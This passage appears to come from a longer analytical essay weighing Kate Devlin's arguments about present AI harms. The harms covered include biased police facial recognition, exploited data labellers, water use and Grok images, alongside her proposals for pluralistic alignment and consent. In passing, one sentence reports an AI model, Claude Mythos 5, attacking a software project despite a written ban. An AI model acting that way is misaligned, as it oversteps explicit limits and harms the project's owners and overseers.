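Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) disagree. They argue that speculation about catastrophe already shapes policy and hinders regulation of present harms. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in September 2023, and critics of the vetoed Californian bill complained that it steered debate towards hypothetical systems. But the paper's main evidence is a review of 81 academic papers that examines the assumptions behind predictions of runaway AI. The review can show that those predictions are weakly argued, but not what legislators would have done without them. Both sides are picking examples, and the Californian bill could support either, because it took up lawmakers' time but did not become law.

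The Bletchley Park summit is better evidence for Devlin's side. The government decided in advance to concentrate on risks that the most powerful systems create or make much worse, such as threats to biosecurity. Swoboda and colleagues defend this as normal for an international meeting, and compare it to climate summits that put global warming ahead of local air pollution. The comparison is weak for some of the harms on Devlin's list, because companies outsource data labelling and buy rare earth minerals across borders, which makes these international problems too. For two days, at least, a government that wanted to lead the world on AI gave these harms little attention. It is harder to say how much regulation this prevented, because a summit does not make law.

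Britain made its clearest decision about bias on 14 February 2025, when the government renamed the AI Safety Institute, the taskforce's successor, as the AI Security Institute. The government wrote in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned".

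Ten days later Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told the chair of the Commons science and technology committee in a letter that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on discrimination, and a programme on AI assurance, but gave no budget for either. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, the announcement confirmed an existing division of work and may not have ended any research on bias.

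Even if bias did lose its place among the institute's priorities, superintelligence does not seem to have replaced it. The new priorities were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle does not mention possible danger from the models themselves until the closing paragraphs of his letter. The same announcement promised a new team on criminal misuse and referred to plans to ban AI tools optimised for making images of child abuse, which is as much a present harm as those on Devlin's list. Birtwistle and the other critics thought that national security was displacing safety, and the AI Now Institute, in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, interpreted the change as a turn towards defence.

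## The harms Devlin puts first and the remedies she proposes

In June 2023, Devlin described discrimination by facial recognition first, followed by poorly paid data workers, hazardous mining for the minerals in computer hardware, and the water that data centres use. In July 2026 she also mentioned sexualised images produced with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. She gives few numbers for any of these harms, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. Police across England and Wales were already searching for suspects with face-matching software that made far more mistakes about some groups than others when the government announced in February 2025 that the AI Security Institute would not focus on bias.

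### Biased facial recognition

The government guide *Police use of facial recognition* describes how the searches work. After a crime, officers gather footage from CCTV, phones or doorbells, and a trained user submits a face from it. The software compares that face with custody photographs in the Police National Database and returns possible matches. Police run thousands of these searches every month.

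Facial recognition software scores how alike two faces are, and someone has to choose the score that counts as a match. A lower threshold finds more real suspects but also flags more innocent people. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the police software for the Home Office and measured, among other things, the false positive identification rate, which is how often a search for someone who isn't in the database returns a match anyway. At a lower threshold, the rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Among Black people, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. These rates apply to that threshold, not to every police search.

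Investigators are supposed to treat a facial recognition match only as a lead, but police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some did not know this, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Some users had also submitted blurred images or images with several faces. A false match therefore usually causes harm only when an officer also makes a mistake.

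Better software can remove much of the bias. The same laboratory tested a different system, which scans crowds in real time, at three thresholds. At the two higher ones it found no statistically significant differences between demographic groups, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement for the database software and that the replacement also had no significant bias, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. Eleven months later the inspectors still described a biased algorithm, but they may have been looking at the old software if the replacement had not yet been installed.

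The police also had a more accurate version available. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported that forces had successfully objected to it, complaining that it produced fewer potential suspects. The bias had been known about for more than a year by then. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, did not hear of the bias until late November 2025, "despite regular engagement with the Home Office", according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), ministers promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

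This case strongly supports Devlin's argument because the harm is measurable, falls on people who never chose to use the technology, and continued after the authorities knew about it.

### Data workers, minerals and water

Devlin calls data workers "ghost workers". She wrote that companies outsource the work to them with little regulation, and that they are poorly paid and often have to look at hate speech, violence and graphic images.

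She returned to the subject two years later with Oriane Peter, a colleague at King's. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) draws on field studies of this work, including one on outsourcing from France to Madagascar. Clients set unrealistic workloads and strict quality requirements, and workers who miss the requirements may end up doing unpaid overtime. Workers therefore learn to give the answer they think the client wants instead of their own. This also affects the model, because a company can hire labellers from many countries and still collect mostly its own opinions. Both texts explain how the harm arises, but they give less sense of its scale because neither includes wages or the number of workers.

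Devlin claims that components such as magnets and transistors need rare earth minerals, which are often mined in countries in the Global South where working conditions are hazardous. By 2026 she had shifted her emphasis to the few countries that control these minerals. AI's share of the responsibility is hard to work out because phones, cars and wind turbines use the same minerals.

Devlin's one environmental statistic, which she credits to unnamed "academics", is that a middle-sized data centre needs 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling. That is about 1.4 million litres if the gallons are American and 1.6 million if they are British. The figure is a poor basis for estimating how much water AI uses today. It describes a single data centre of unstated location and design, but water use varies greatly because some centres cool by evaporating water and others recirculate it. Data centres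 also do plenty of work unrelated to AI. In 2026 Devlin spoke of the effect on "the local environment", which describes the problem better, because using a million litres may be trivial in a wet region but serious in a dry one.

### Sexualised images and lost jobs

The Grok images harm people differently from biased software, which fails at its task. An image generator that undresses a stranger in a photograph does what its user asked but harms someone else. The company's decision about which requests to refuse therefore matters as much as its engineers' skill. Devlin cited the images as an example of how quickly one product can undo years of work by women trying to make technology less hostile to them.

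Devlin's list of harms does not include job losses. According to its standfirst, the summary under the headline, the 2023 article looks at "the real threats to employment", but the article discusses exploited labour instead. The closest it comes to discussing unemployment is the remark that "Copywriters panicked" when ChatGPT came out. Editors often write standfirsts, so Devlin may not be responsible for the mismatch. When she mentioned jobs in 2026, she did not say whether she expected large losses.

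Devlin's list of present harms leaves out job losses, which is a sizeable gap given how many people worry about them. A separate King's College London survey, *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), found that seven in ten of the UK public were worried about AI's economic effects, and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it creates. Such worry is not evidence that jobs are disappearing, and Devlin may have left the subject out because in 2023 job loss from AI was still mostly a prediction.

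### Companies, defaults and power

Devlin thinks these harms have a common source. "AI is all about power," she told Byline Times in July 2026. A handful of companies, mostly on the US west coast, control the tools and the information that goes into and comes out of them. That information is mostly English and Western, so the answers give "quite a narrow viewpoint". The companies also build AI into operating systems and search engines and switch it on by default, so people have to find out how to turn it off.

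She also argues that products reflect the people who build them, citing Apple's health app, which launched with no way to track periods. In November 2023, Devlin published a chapter on this theme, *Power in AI: Inequality Within and Without the Algorithm*, in a handbook on gender, communication and women's human rights. In an undated video summary for *TL;DR Shorts* from about the same period, Kundu reports Devlin as saying that AI is not a matter of existential risk, but that people should care about the imbalance of power in AI research. This is Kundu's paraphrase, and it is blunter than anything in Devlin's 2023 article.

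Taking power from companies would not be enough for Devlin. When Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI in May 2026, she welcomed his view that technology companies have too much power, but asked whether the Catholic Church should be the one to decide instead. The facial recognition case supports her caution, because public bodies kept the biased system.

### Who a language model is aligned with

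In her 2023 drone example, Devlin called the people who gave the order "we". Two years later, she and Peter asked who that "we" is.

Peter and Devlin start with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that OpenAI credits for much of ChatGPT's success. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they preferred. The raters and the developers who instruct them are a small group, and OpenAI's own researchers wrote that no system can match everyone's preferences at once. RLHF also makes a model's answers less varied, an effect called mode collapse, so minority views that remain in the training data may disappear from the output. Peter and Devlin conclude that models often cause harm "because of who they are aligned with", not because alignment has failed. They borrow from the philosopher Michel Foucault the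 idea that power and knowledge reinforce each other. Rich institutions can afford to train models, the models spread those institutions' outlook, and that outlook comes to seem normal.

In their view, asking more people for their opinions doesn't solve this if the company can ignore the replies. Anthropic gathered principles for its models from about 1,000 Americans. These overlapped little with the company's own, yet it adopted only one of them in its later models.

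Peter and Devlin want alignment to include context, pluralism and participation. They want developers to specify a model's use and intended users, disagreement to be preserved instead of averaged away, and the people affected to have real control. They apply these ideas to two invented products.

The first is a chatbot that informs voters before an election. A democratic institution or trusted third party would run it instead of a technology company. It would look up passages in an approved set of sources and could only cite or summarise them. RLHF might suit this case, because mode collapse is useful when voters who ask the same question should get the same answer. That answer would set out the range of reasonable positions, a design called Overton pluralism. Political parties, citizens and independent monitors would agree on how the chatbot should behave, and a central authority would decide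 if they could not.

The second is a video game in which one language model speaks for all the minor characters. Variety matters more than consistency here, so Peter and Devlin prefer low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of adjustments to add to it. Each community would train its own adjustments, and the game would load the right set whenever a character from that community spoke. The community could license its adjustments to a studio and withdraw the licence if it disliked the storyline. The precedent is a Māori community that licenses its own data. Members who disagreed with their community could split off, as "bankers for Bitcoin" might from other bankers.

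The game is the more convincing of the two, because the licence gives people something they can take away. But they would still depend on a base model that someone else had trained, and its biases might remain despite the adjustments. Freely downloadable models reduce that dependence but don't end it. Many communities would also lack the money or the expertise. And since a violent group could train a set of adjustments too, Peter and Devlin suggest that studios may have to moderate the results, which would return some of the power to the studios.

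A more serious problem with the voter chatbot is that a state running it gains influence over what voters read about the government. Peter and Devlin rely on broad participation to prevent this, but their central authority would make the final decision when the parties disagree, which is when neutrality matters most.

Nobody has tested either design, and the paper calls for such tests. The closest evidence comes from a pilot study, *CALMA*, in which two communities came up with their own criteria for judging language models and raised priorities that standard benchmarks leave out. This suggests that developers miss things users care about, though being heard in a pilot gives users much less than control.

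The proposals also address only the half of the alignment problem that concerns whose values a model should follow. They would do little about a model that doesn't reliably follow anyone's values, as when Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project despite a written ban.

### Consent and the 2026 survey

Devlin's main remedy is consent, which she defines in King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) as people having a say over when and how they encounter AI and being able to "opt out where it matters".

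The evidence that people want this comes from a survey by her own institute and Responsible AI UK. For *AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026), Deltapoll questioned 2,055 UK adults between 12 and 15 June 2026 and found that 42% deliberately limit how much AI they use. Concern about privacy, security and compliance was the most common reason, at 29%, followed by a preference for working the way they already do, at 22%. Byline Times wrongly attributed the whole 42% to worries about privacy and security.

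The survey also found that 70% think it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. This is better evidence for Devlin's point about consent, although it measures what people believe, not what they can avoid. Some of the 70% may be happy with the situation. Others clearly aren't, such as the respondent quoted by Roar News who wrote, "although I use it every day I really wish it wasn't a thing".

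Opinion has become only slightly more negative. The share who see more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52%, and the share who see more benefits fell from 38% to 34%.

Consent works best for harms to users, such as when a search engine feeds their words back into a model. It does much less for the people on Devlin's 2023 list. A suspect cannot opt out of a police database, and switching off a chatbot does not help the person who labelled its training data. Those harms need employment law, rules for the police and limits on water use, which Devlin's published remedies barely mention.

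### Design, fines and education

Devlin made her other proposals in the Byline Times interview, and most of them concern social media. She would change the algorithms that choose what people see, end the "infinite scroll" so that sessions have a natural stopping point, and stop videos from playing automatically. Companies would have to agree to these changes or the government would have to impose them. She suspects that ministers are reluctant because they want American investment and don't want to annoy Washington.

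She also wants penalties that companies would notice. She said current fines are "a drop in the ocean", but did not say how large they should be. She also said that regulators such as Ofcom and the ICO move far more slowly than the companies. Regulators cannot punish problems that nobody has told them about, as with the police software. Compulsory testing and disclosure would probably do more than larger fines to solve this.

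Finally, Devlin would teach "critical AI literacy", so that people understand how these systems work and how they can manipulate. Ignorance does not seem to be the main reason people avoid AI, since the survey found that Gen Z are more likely than millennials or boomers both to use it regularly and to limit their use. Her proposal might do the most good among professionals who act on a system's output, like the investigators who mistook a match for evidence.

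### Chatbot deaths and the under-16 ban

Devlin resists alarm about present harms as well as distant ones. She told Byline Times that she sees nothing wrong with someone finding "genuine happiness" with an AI companion, which she compared to an attachment to a fictional character. She thinks it becomes damaging if it harms the person's life every day. She called suicides linked to chatbots "edge" cases, "a tiny number in proportion to the millions and millions of users". She said OpenAI has up to a billion regular users, and companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI have perhaps 20 to 30 million. But she added that the deaths "absolutely should not" be dismissed and that something needs to be done about them.

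But grave harm is a standard reason to regulate a product with very many users, even when the harm is rare. Authorities withdraw medicines that help most patients and kill a few. If a chatbot contributed to the death of one user in a million, 1,000 of a billion users would die. Knowing that the proportion of users harmed is small therefore helps little in deciding whether to act, though it does help in choosing a remedy that doesn't make the product worse for everyone else.

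Nobody knows the real proportion. Devlin herself complained that companies keep their data from researchers, who have to rely on discussion forums and self-reported incidents. Known cases could be a fraction of the total. They could also overstate the harm chatbots cause, because among a billion people some would have taken their own lives without ever using one. Her complaint about access to the data is more persuasive than her estimate that the number is tiny.

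She is also unimpressed by the government's plan to ban under-16s from social media, which she called "vibes-based rather than evidence-based". She cited a study that followed 100,000 Australian children and did not find the harms that campaigners claim, and said that children in Australia easily get around the country's ban. She fears that age checks would give private companies everyone's biometric data, that lonely children would lose communities that help them, and that 16-year-olds would arrive on the open internet with no experience of it.

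The objections about privacy and evasion are strong. The appeal to evidence is weaker, because researchers can find no harm to the average child while a few children suffer badly, and those few are the ones parents worry about. Devlin also offered no evidence that ending infinite scroll or autoplay would protect these children. Her alternative of changing a platform's design does have a practical advantage over the ban, because it protects adults too and nobody has to prove their age.
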